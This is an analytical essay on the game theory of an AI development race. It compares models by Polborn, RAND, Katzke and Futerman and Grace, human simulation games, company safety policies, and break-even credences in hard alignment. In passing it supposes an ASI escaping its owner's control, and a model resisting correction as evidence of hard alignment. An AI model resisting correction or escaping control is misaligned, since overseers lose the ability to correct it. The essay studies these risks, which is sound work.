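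Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model. In a crowded industry it also makes AGI more dangerous, but when there are few firms, the extra resources can increase safety work as well as speed. The researchers therefore see some merit in limiting the number of competitors and supporting the ones that remain.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of players, although Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper. In the 2025 model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the risk of catastrophe for everybody. A player that is stricter than the others therefore lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all the players choose the same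 restrictions, and how loose those are depends only on the player that cares most about winning.

The danger in this model appears as soon as there are two players, and adding more reduces it. Among N equal players, the temptation to loosen restrictions is proportional to

(N − 1)/(N(N + π)),

where π is the value of winning divided by the cost of a catastrophe. If π is 0.5, going from two players to five weakens the temptation by about a quarter, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. The result needs π to be small, though. If π is 5, going from two players to three strengthens the temptation by a sixth. Two players are the worst case only when π is below 1, meaning that a catastrophe would cost more than winning would gain.

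The disagreement comes from the value of π and from how a new competitor affects existing firms. In the 2026 model it takes resources away from them, while in Polborn's earlier model it leaves them as strong as before. New AI companies partly fit both models, because they raise new money but compete with other firms for the same chips and researchers.

Competition can even slow deployment. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a firm may wait for its rivals to experiment first so that it can learn from their results. But they also find that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar.

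### Evidence from people playing the race

Since 2018, researchers have run Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which participants play governments and technology companies trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, about 200 hours of play. An independent specialist questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

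The facilitators recalled that companies usually ended up racing, and that they often talked up safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Races also tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. This resembles the desperate laggard described by Stafford and colleagues, except that here the laggard attacks the leader instead of deploying unsafe AI.

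These are the impressions of people who helped run the game. They designed it around race-like conditions and used it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The games show that people find it natural to cut safety in this situation, and they suggest ways a race could go wrong. But no comparison group played with one dominant developer, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the rivals being close.

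In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. In each round, a player chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Unsafe moves increased a player's own risk of an accident, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

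Both predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60 percent, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict how it played. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to each other. The odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one.

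The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just made safe moves, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for the player's first move. If the player had just made an unsafe move, being ahead didn't reduce the odds of another.

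The experiment also can't test whether close competition lowers safety. Every pair raced under the same rules, and a player's position depended partly on earlier choices, so risky players could end up ahead because they took risks. Winners made more unsafe moves on average than losers. A better test would assign leads at random and compare small leads with large ones.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models on the same game and found that they followed more extreme strategies than people do. The models are therefore poor substitutes for human players in an experiment like this, but their behaviour could matter if developers let AI systems make more of these decisions.

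### What AI companies have done

Some companies have written policies that could let them lower their own standards in response to a rival's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

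Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in 2025. If a rival had passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that its contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also press the US government to regulate.

The reasoning in these clauses is closer to Polborn's model than to the 2013 one. If the least careful developer determines the danger, extra care by the others achieves little. A rival's lack of safeguards triggers the clauses, and closeness matters only because a rival that is far behind has no such system to release. The clauses show what the companies allowed themselves to do, but not whether they did it.

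Evidence about testing is harder to interpret. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers days to do work that had previously taken months. Competition is an obvious explanation, but a company might also need less time because it has automated some tests or is releasing smaller updates more often.

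*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also argues that competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because customers want products that work and safety is hard to separate from quality. The paper is concerned about rare catastrophes, which customers can't observe and which firms under pressure to increase revenue have little reason to study. If that is right, a close race could improve everyday reliability while making loss of control more likely, and total safety spending would not reveal the added risk.

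Comparisons between companies weakly suggest that laggards are less prepared. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for how well companies were prepared to manage extreme risks in the summer of 2025. The best grades were Anthropic's D and Google DeepMind's D−. Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, which were behind on capability, all received an F. But these companies also differ in their founders' beliefs, the laws they work under and how much they publish, any of which could explain the grades.

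To isolate the effect of closeness, a researcher would have to watch the same company while its lead changed and everything else stayed the same. But by the time a rival catches up, the company's models, finances and testing methods have all changed too. The record can still rule out the most extreme version of the claim, that close rivals take no precautions. In July 2025, while Chinese competitors were releasing strong open models, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to do more safety tests. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's released models for signs of misalignment. The models that include luck also predict that close rivals will take some precautions.

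Neither example required much sacrifice, however. The delay lasted weeks and did not affect OpenAI's main products, while the joint tests covered models that were already on the market. The more recent White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, also required little sacrifice. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. The audits may well reduce the risk, but each company still has as much to gain from going faster as it did before signing.

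## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

Unlike the White House accord, an agreement to slow down would require each side to give something up. Rivals could keep such an agreement if the race is an assurance game, in which each side wants to slow down if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would break the agreement even if it were certain the other would keep it.

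### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Supporters of racing say that the United States and China might both prefer that nobody build ASI, but that each would still rather build it, whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarizes their view this way and rejects it. The view usually rests on the beliefs that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, that a country could break an agreement in secret, and that the loser would be unable to retaliate.

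Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that ASI would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The threat of retaliation deters nuclear-armed states from attacking each other. An ASI that could disable a rival's nuclear forces would remove that deterrent, and the loser would have no second round in which to punish the winner. Katzke and Futerman also report that supporters of racing think an agreement would need extremely reliable inspections, which these supporters consider impossible.

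These are good reasons to race against a rival who is racing, which is also the right choice in an assurance game. A prisoner's dilemma also requires a side to prefer racing when it is sure that its rival won't (T > R). Fear of losing can't explain that preference, at least if restraint means not building, because nobody loses to a rival who isn't building, so the racer must want something from winning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for example, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and a government with that aim might race against a rival it trusted completely.

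*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives an economic reason for T to be higher than R. People can check only a limited amount of AI output, and checking is expensive. Whoever deploys unchecked AI keeps the savings but shares the hidden risks with everyone else. The paper describes a "geopolitical safety prisoner's dilemma" in which countries give up checks to preserve their relative capability, and it concludes that slowing down unilaterally is not an option.

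This reasoning works best when the country that causes a harm suffers little of it, as with a general loss of trust in software. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that would also destroy that country, because a government that expected to suffer the full harm of losing control would have to weigh that harm against the savings.

### Why a decisive win would also be dangerous

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that ASI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this is true, racing is dangerous in several ways.

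One danger of racing is war. If an American ASI could end China's ability to retaliate, China would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. China might not attack if it didn't understand what ASI could do, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States could try to hide the project, but the data centres and energy use would be hard to conceal. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep up by stealing the research.

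Another danger is losing control of the ASI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but argue that a decisive advantage makes it worse and more likely. A system that can defeat the world's armed forces can also defeat its owner. A decisive advantage also probably requires a very rapid jump in capabilities, since gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Such a jump would leave little time to develop new ways of controlling the system.

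Even an ASI that remained under control would give a few people in a company or government a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country, making a coup much easier. Someone who wants America to win the race in order to protect liberal democracy therefore has to consider whether democracy would survive there if it won.

How much these dangers change the game depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care above all about their own survival and security, an assumption international relations scholars call defensive realism. For such a state, a safe win is no better than a world in which nobody builds ASI and its rivals leave it alone. Any danger at all then puts R above T and makes the race an assurance game. A state that also wants the wealth or dominance ASI could bring prefers mutual restraint only if the probability of danger exceeds some break-even level.

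The assumption of a decisive advantage is open to dispute. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect its systems from networks. If Fearon is right, losing the race is less terrible and there is less reason to run it, but China also has less reason to start a war over it. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a country might attack to prevent a first strike that was never possible.

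### How much trust does restraint need?

Katzke and Futerman print this matrix for their trust dilemma, or assurance game:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The text says that each side should defect if the other does, which fits the matrix only if the first number in each cell belongs to the column player. The payoffs are then R = 10 for mutual cooperation, T = 2 for defecting against a cooperator, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector, which is an assurance game. By convention, however, the first number belongs to the row player. On that reading, if the other side cooperates, the row player gets 10 for cooperating and 0 for defecting; if the other side defects, the row player gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperating is always better, so the matrix would describe a harmony game, in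 which neither side needs to trust the other.

Suppose one side believes that the other will hold back with probability q. Holding back is worth 10q to it, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. It should hold back if 10q is more than 1 + q, which means that q must be above 1/9, or about 11 percent. For any assurance game, the trust needed is

q = (P − S)/((P − S) + (R − T)).

A side loses P − S by holding back while its rival races, and R − T by racing while its rival holds back.

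Katzke and Futerman say that the trust needed falls as mutual restraint becomes better compared with a mutual race. Because the two outcomes are so far apart in an ASI race, they conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice. However, the trust needed also depends on S, the payoff to a side that holds back while its rival races. Lowering S from 0 to −20 in their matrix raises the trust needed from 11 to 72 percent, even though mutual restraint is still worth 10 and a mutual race is still worth 1. A decisive advantage could easily lower S this much, since it leaves a side that holds back alone at the mercy of its rival.

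They also give an example in which cooperation requires far more trust than it does in the matrix. The United States is about to develop ASI and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead. It considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, so a state concerned with its survival develops the ASI. It would stop only if it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10 percent, which means being more than 90 percent confident that China would hold back.

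In this example, the trust needed is always 100 percent minus the chance that going ahead ends in disaster. If the risks of war and of a coup raised that chance to 40 percent, 60 percent trust would be enough. For the trust needed to fall to the 11 percent in the matrix, going ahead would have to end in disaster 89 percent of the time.

Verification can supply some of the missing trust. Suppose the United States needs 90 percent trust and initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is cheating. If inspections that catch 75 percent of cheating find nothing, that chance falls to just under 10 percent, which is barely low enough. If the initial suspicion is 50 percent, inspections have to catch 89 percent of cheating. But if the United States needs only 60 percent trust, inspections can miss two thirds of cheating, even with the same 50 percent suspicion. Katzke and Futerman are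 therefore right that verification can be imperfect, but how imperfect depends on how dangerous each government believes its own project to be. These calculations also assume that inspections never raise false alarms and that they find violations early enough for the other side to respond.

Promises are a poor substitute for inspections because a side that is secretly racing would make the same promise as an honest one. In both the matrix and the example, it also wants its rival to hold back. Katzke and Futerman suggest that states could trust each other simply because each knows the other is rational and has no reason to cheat. That isn't enough, because a rational state that expects its rival to race will race too.

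They are fairly optimistic about inspections. With current methods, an ASI project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring built into chips could add evidence. They acknowledge that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power. Catalini and colleagues expect efficiency improvements to make hardware limits ineffective over time.

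Researchers also disagree about how much inspectors would have to see. Katzke and Futerman draw on political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's theory that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones and it isn't widely used in the economy. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors would have to see both military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but make an exception for ASI, which they expect to be a distinct project that nobody yet depends on. This exception is hard to defend if companies reach ASI by improving the models they already sell, since they would then use the same data centres to build ASI and to run their commercial models.

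### The RAND model

The model by Abraham and colleagues shows more exactly how one kind of game turns into the other. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates beyond the baseline pace. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, where x is below one half.

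If its rival stays at the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. So there is a dividing line:

- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is less than c, it is an assurance game.

Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. The dividing line is then 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. These are the payoffs on either side of it:

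| | Formula | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline (R) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerating alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| At baseline alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both accelerating (P) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |

When c = 1, a country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its payoff from 6 to 6.6. When c = 3, accelerating lowers its payoff from 6 to 4.6, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

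Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both games, however large c becomes. Once its rival accelerates, a country bears c whether or not it accelerates too, but accelerating improves its chance of being first. The shared danger therefore doesn't affect its choice, as in the race to deploy first that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes. Convincing both governments that AGI is extremely dangerous would make restraint possible, but it wouldn't be enough to stop the race.

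The trust needed for restraint is (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, or 1.6/c with these numbers. That is 80 percent when c is 2, 53 percent when c is 3 and 32 percent when c is 5. A country that sees a 50 percent chance of its rival accelerating should hold back only if c is above 3.2, twice the dividing line. The trust needed falls to the 1/9 in Katzke and Futerman's matrix only when c reaches 14.4. If acceleration added a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a c that high would require the catastrophe to be 12 times as bad as coming second instead of first. Many people would say that human extinction is far worse than that, but a government that fears subjugation as much as extinction would not.

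Making the prize less unequal also helps. If the second country could expect 6 instead of 2, perhaps because the first had agreed to share the benefits, the dividing line would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, and the trust needed at any c above the old line would halve. Restraint is also easier if rushing gains a country little. At x = 0.45, the line is only 0.4.

Mutual acceleration persists here because of the assumption that one hasty country is enough to bring the full danger. If the cost instead arises only when a hasty country comes first, holding back against a racing rival has a 30 percent chance of preventing the danger. With the same numbers, holding back is then the better choice once c is above about 5.3. Above that value the game is harmony, and neither country needs to trust the other to hold back.

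Abraham and colleagues note that the game would also change if two hasty countries were more dangerous than one. If one hasty country lowers each country's payoff by 1 and two lower it by 3, the payoffs are T = 6.6, R = 6, S = 3.4 and P = 3, which is a game of chicken. They call chicken generally unrealistic for AGI within their model, but this modest change produces it.

The order of moves also matters. In the basic model, the countries choose at the same time, but one could instead choose first and let the other see its choice before responding. At c = 3, the second country copies the first. The first therefore gets 6 if it holds back and 3 if it accelerates, so it holds back. At c = 1, the second country accelerates whatever the first does, so the first accelerates too. Visible restraint can therefore lead both countries to hold back in an assurance game, but not in a one-off prisoner's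 dilemma. The restraint has to be hard to reverse, though, or the second country can't rely on it lasting.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the related argument that racing makes opponents more likely to race. That can be a strong reason for restraint in an assurance game, but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where the rival would race anyway.

### When AGI could arrive in any round

Countries choose their pace repeatedly, and a second version of the RAND model represents this as a series of rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, in which case both countries collect an interim return from the AI they have so far. Each gets C if both are at the baseline. If one accelerates alone, it gets F.

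If each country picks a pace and keeps it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

If c is 1, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, and AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 0.15. If the baseline yields more than 0.15 extra per round, for example because more reliable products sell better, restraint becomes an equilibrium even though it wasn't one in the single-round game. At a 50 percent chance of AGI per round, the baseline would need to yield more than 0.6 extra.

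Interim returns can also have the opposite effect. At c = 3 and a 20 percent chance of AGI per round, restraint stops being an equilibrium if the payoff per round from accelerating alone exceeds the payoff from mutual restraint by more than 0.35. This effect seems more likely for companies that earn money by releasing a better model before their competitors do. Two such developers could agree that the final race is too dangerous and still accelerate for the interim profits.

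Countries may do better if they can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues examine a strategy called grim trigger, in which both stay at the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. To isolate the effect of this threat, suppose that interim returns are the same at either pace. The cheating country gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it brings on the danger of a permanent race. If the rival responds after one round, restraint holds as long as

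c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

At a 20 percent chance of AGI per round, this lowers the dividing line from 1.6 to 0.32, so the earlier prisoner's dilemma with c = 1 no longer prevents cooperation. Slow detection removes much of this benefit. Extending the same calculation gives a line of 0.78 if the rival needs three rounds to notice and respond, and 1.43 if it needs ten. The line also rises as AGI gets closer, reaching 1.28 at an 80 percent chance per round even if the rival responds after one round.

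The model probably makes this kind of cooperation look easier than it is, because p stays the same whatever the countries do. In the model, acceleration changes who gets AGI and how dangerous it is, but doesn't make it arrive sooner. A real breakout would shorten the time available for a response.

### Penalties and sabotage

If trust is low, an agreement could also punish cheating. One proposal that Abraham and colleagues collect from earlier work, including Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025), is an international consortium modelled on Cold War arms control. It would have real-time access to the most advanced models and penalise countries that broke the rules.

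In the RAND model with c = 1, a penalty just above 0.6 on any country that accelerates makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. But two countries that expect each other to accelerate will still do so unless the penalty is above 1.6 and applies even when both have broken the agreement. By then, neither is in a good position to punish the other, so the penalty would have to come from outside. Catalini and colleagues propose something like this, a coalition of democracies that would admit AI services to its markets only if they met verifiable safety standards. This could work on companies that need those customers. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival, and the threat of lost sales seems unlikely to outweigh it.

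Countries might also attack each other's projects. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant choice for both is to sabotage the other. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. In the RAND model, by contrast, repeated play with a grim trigger helps to sustain restraint through the threat of retaliation. Repeated play gives countries more chances to punish cheating but also more chances to harm each other, so it doesn't reliably help.

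Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would disable any rival project that aimed at dominance, by means ranging from covert interference to physical attacks. If the threat were credible, a country would gain very little by racing alone, which would make the game more like an assurance game. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because each country's options short of nuclear weapons are so limited.

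Cooperation becomes possible in Root's analysis when he adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. He has in mind cooperation on non-proliferation, which could mean that the two leading powers prevent others from getting the most dangerous systems while continuing to develop their own.

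## At what credence in hard alignment does racing stop paying?

Suppose two rivals have agreed not to build ASI, and each trusts the other to keep the agreement. Whether one of them should still break it depends on how likely it thinks its own AI is to cause a catastrophe. Above some break-even probability, breaking the agreement isn't worthwhile. The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a simple formula for that probability.

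### The formula

Let W be how much better a safe win is than nobody building, and D how much worse a catastrophe is than nobody building. From here on, q is the probability that whoever builds ASI first loses control of it. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. A side that builds alone can expect

(1 − q)W − qD,

which is less than 0 when

q > W/(W + D).

The break-even probability is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as a win is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay treats nine times as conservative and 99 times as plausible, because a catastrophe would mean a complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction.

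The formula leaves out how bad losing to the rival would be and the odds of winning a race, because both matter only if the rival builds too. The dividing line in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues includes both, because someone in that model still builds AGI when the two countries cooperate.

The AI researcher Katja Grace made a similar argument four years earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In her model, each side has ten units of value to lose. Building uses up one unit, a lone builder takes everything the other side has, and any building at all brings a 50 percent chance that both lose everything. Building alone is worth −1, compared with 0 if nobody builds. If the rival builds, building is worth −6 and abstaining −10. Each side therefore does better by making the same choice as the other.

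The essay leaves out the cost of building. Including it lowers the break-even probability in Grace's example from 50 to 45 percent. It also lowers the second threshold, above which a side shouldn't build even if its rival does, from 100 to 90 percent. Above 90 percent, the chance of a safe outcome is too small to justify the cost.

### From risk to credence in hard alignment

Most people don't have a single figure for q. They are unsure whether alignment is easy or hard, and they would give a different risk in each case. If h is their credence (degree of belief) that it is hard, then

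q = h × (risk if hard) + (1 − h) × (risk if easy).

"Hard" here means that alignment often fails at the level of effort a racing developer would make. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose the risk is 2 percent if alignment is easy and 60 percent if it is hard. Each break-even probability then corresponds to a credence of (q − 0.02)/0.58:

| How bad a catastrophe is | Break-even risk | Break-even credence in hard alignment |
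|---|---|---|
| As bad as a win is good (D = W) | 50% | 83% |
| Twice as bad | 33% | 54% |
| Four times as bad | 20% | 31% |
| Nine times as bad | 10% | 14% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | none: breaking the agreement never pays |

Someone who thinks alignment is probably easy can still have good reason to keep a joint halt. At D = 9W, a one-in-seven chance that alignment is hard is enough to justify the halt. In the last row, even the 2 percent risk from easy alignment is too high to justify racing.

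The result depends heavily on how dangerous hard alignment would be. If the risk in that case were 30 percent instead of 60, the break-even credence at D = 9W would double to 29 percent. At D = W, no credence would be high enough to make racing the worse choice, since even someone certain that alignment was hard would put the risk at only 30 percent.

When a credence is close to the line, a little evidence can change the decision. Suppose a government starts at 10 percent and then sees a model resist correction in a way that is three times as likely if alignment is hard. Its credence should rise to 25 percent, well past the 14 percent line. But the halt is stable only if both governments are past the line. If one government's credence is 30 percent and the other's is 10 percent, the second would gain by breaking the agreement, and the first has reason to suspect that it will.

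### If the rival might build anyway

Real governments can't be certain that a rival will hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States cares only about survival, so W is 0 and a 10 percent risk would be more than enough to keep it in a trusted halt. It builds ASI anyway, because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will if it doesn't.

The essay's formula can be extended to cover this case. Let L be the cost of a safe loss, and r the probability that the rival builds if one's own side doesn't. As in Katzke and Futerman's example, suppose that one's own side is about to finish and is sure to be first if it goes ahead, and that the rival's AI would be equally risky. Building is worth (1 − q)W − qD, and abstaining is worth −r((1 − q)L + qD). The two are equal when

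q = (W + rL)/(W + rL + (1 − r)D).

With r at 0, this is the original formula. As r rises, the cost of losing comes back in. The table gives the break-even risk for a catastrophe nine times as bad as a win is good, with the credence from the same illustration in brackets:

| Chance that the rival builds | Losing costs as much as winning gains (L = W) | Losing is as bad as a catastrophe (L = 9W) |
|---|---|---|
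| 0% | 10% (14%) | 10% (14%) |
| 20% | 14% (21%) | 28% (45%) |
| 50% | 25% (40%) | 55% (91%) |
| 80% | 50% (83%) | 82% (none) |

These figures help with a disagreement that prompted the essay. It quotes Hunter Ash, a supporter of racing, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%", because a rival could build ASI in secret. The essay replies that the threshold is that high only if a catastrophe is no worse than a win is good. That is correct for a halt that both sides trust, but Ash is worried about a halt they don't trust. At D = 9W, a 50 percent threshold is right for someone who sees an 80 percent chance that the rival will build anyway, or a 44 percent chance if losing would be as bad as a catastrophe. Much of this dispute is therefore about how likely the rival is to build anyway (r), which inspections could lower, rather than how dangerous AI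 is.

Katzke and Futerman's example also depends heavily on treating domination by a rival as being as bad as extinction. They quote an opposing view from the physicist Arthur Compton, who would rather have accepted Nazi rule than risk the first atomic test destroying the atmosphere and ending humanity. If the United States thought domination was one ninth as bad as extinction, its break-even risk would fall from 20 to 2.7 percent, and it would stop racing.

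### If the rival is certain to build

In the basic model, building is the better choice if the rival will build regardless. Suppose both sides are equally careful, have equal chances of winning, and think that losing is as bad as winning is good. A side that builds can expect −qD, because a safe win and a safe loss are equally likely and cancel out. A side that abstains can expect −(1 − q)W − qD. Building is therefore better by (1 − q)W, which is positive for every q below 1.

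As in the RAND model, the threshold for deploying AGI doesn't depend on how bad a catastrophe would be, because abstaining doesn't prevent one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that waits keeps the peace. In that case, the more destructive retaliation would be, the larger the prize needed to justify a first strike. If a strike has a 50 percent chance of working and launching it means losing 1 unit of value, the prize has to be worth 12 units when a failed strike loses another 10, and 22 when it loses another 20.

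This changes if a second racer adds to the danger, for example by making the first one hurry. Let q₁ be the risk when the rival builds alone and q₂ the risk when both race. Abstaining is then better when

(q₂ − q₁)D > (1 − q₁)W.

If D is 9W and the rival alone would bring a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a side should stay out of the race if joining would push the risk above 20 percent. If D equals W, it should never stay out, because joining would be no worse than staying out even if it made catastrophe certain.

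The same comparison gives a threshold credence for holding back alone. In the earlier illustration, suppose that a race raises the risk from 60 to 80 percent if alignment is hard and makes no difference if it is easy. At D = 9W, a side whose rival is racing should hold back if its own credence in hard alignment is above 41 percent. The threshold for a trusted joint halt is 14 percent. Roussel and colleagues also find thresholds for pausing alone, which in their model depend on who is ahead.

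#### When one side is more careful

If one side is more careful, the choice depends on whose victory is better, and the odds of winning no longer matter. At D = 9W and L = W, a side facing a rival with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe should let that rival win if its own risk is above 24 percent. If the rival's risk is 30 percent, the threshold rises to 44 percent.

Each side is likely to think it is the more careful one. Suppose each puts the risk at 5 percent if it builds ASI and 20 percent if the other does. Because 5 percent is below the 10 percent line, each would break a halt even if it fully trusted the other to keep it. If both instead put the risk at 12.5 percent whoever built ASI, both would keep a halt they trusted. When each side overrates its own safety, an assurance game can become a prisoner's dilemma even if the average estimate of the danger stays the same.

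A careful side can also make its rival safer by sharing what it learns. In Grace's spreadsheet model, each side divides its effort between safety and capability, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other. In one case, an unaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival does no safety work, and putting all its effort into safety cuts a side's chance of winning from 50 percent to zero. That side's best choice is still to put everything into safety.

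The result depends on the rival's victory being fairly good. In Grace's case, the rival's aligned AGI would lead to the best outcome 95 percent of the time. In a simplified version with the essay's payoffs, where D is 9W and one side's safety work cuts the rival's risk from 7 to 3.5 percent, giving up the race is worthwhile only if a safe loss is worth at least 0.3W more than nobody building AGI. If losing is as bad as winning is good, racing is still better.

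### If cooperation only delays AGI

So far, cooperation has meant that nobody builds AGI, but it could also mean pausing and then building a safer one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates such a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. In the simulation, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if both race at full speed. A joint pause with continued safety research lowers it to 27 percent if the pause lasts 12 months and to 7 percent if it lasts 24.

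These figures come from an illustrative scenario based on the assumptions that full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk and that the danger ends once the first country succeeds. If the follower's project instead remains dangerous until it is finished, the 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79 percent.

To see how a later AGI changes the break-even probability, suppose that a pause leaves a fraction f of the danger and that both sides have equal chances afterwards. With L = W, each side can expect −fqD from the pause, and breaking it stops paying when

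q(1 − f)D > (1 − q)W.

The table extends this to other values of a safe loss, again with D = 9W. If a safe loss is worth 0.8W, the loser gets most of the benefits.

| What a safe loss is worth | Nobody ever builds | Pause leaves a third of the danger | Pause leaves a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −W | 10% | 14.3% | 11.0% |
| 0 | 10% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| 0.8W | 10% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

A pause is easier to sustain than a permanent halt if losing is tolerable, because both sides can look forward to the benefits. It is harder to sustain if losing is as bad as winning is good, because the contest after the pause has no value on average and still carries some danger. An agreement to share the benefits would make losing less bad, which would move the sides down the table.

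The fraction f could be small if alignment mainly takes time, but it stays close to 1 if alignment often fails however long people work on it.

### If the treaty might fail

A leader who signs a treaty takes a different risk, which is that the treaty collapses after the leader has given up its advantage. Suppose that a leader would win a race today with 80 percent probability. If it signs, the treaty holds with probability s and nobody builds. If the treaty fails, the race resumes with the two sides level, or with the former leader behind and only 20 percent likely to win. With D = 9W and L = W, racing today at a 20 percent risk of catastrophe is worth

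0.8 × (0.8 − 0.2)W − 0.2 × 9W = −1.32W.

A failed treaty that leaves the sides level is worth −1.8W, since the chances of winning and losing cancel out. Signing is therefore better if (1 − s) × 1.8 is less than 1.32, which means that the treaty has to have at least a 27 percent chance of holding. The same calculation at other risks gives:

| Risk of catastrophe (credence in hard alignment) | Chance of holding needed if failure leaves the sides level | Chance needed if failure leaves the leader behind |
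|---|---|---|
| 5% (5%) | no chance is high enough | no chance is high enough |
| 10% (14%) | 60% | 75% |
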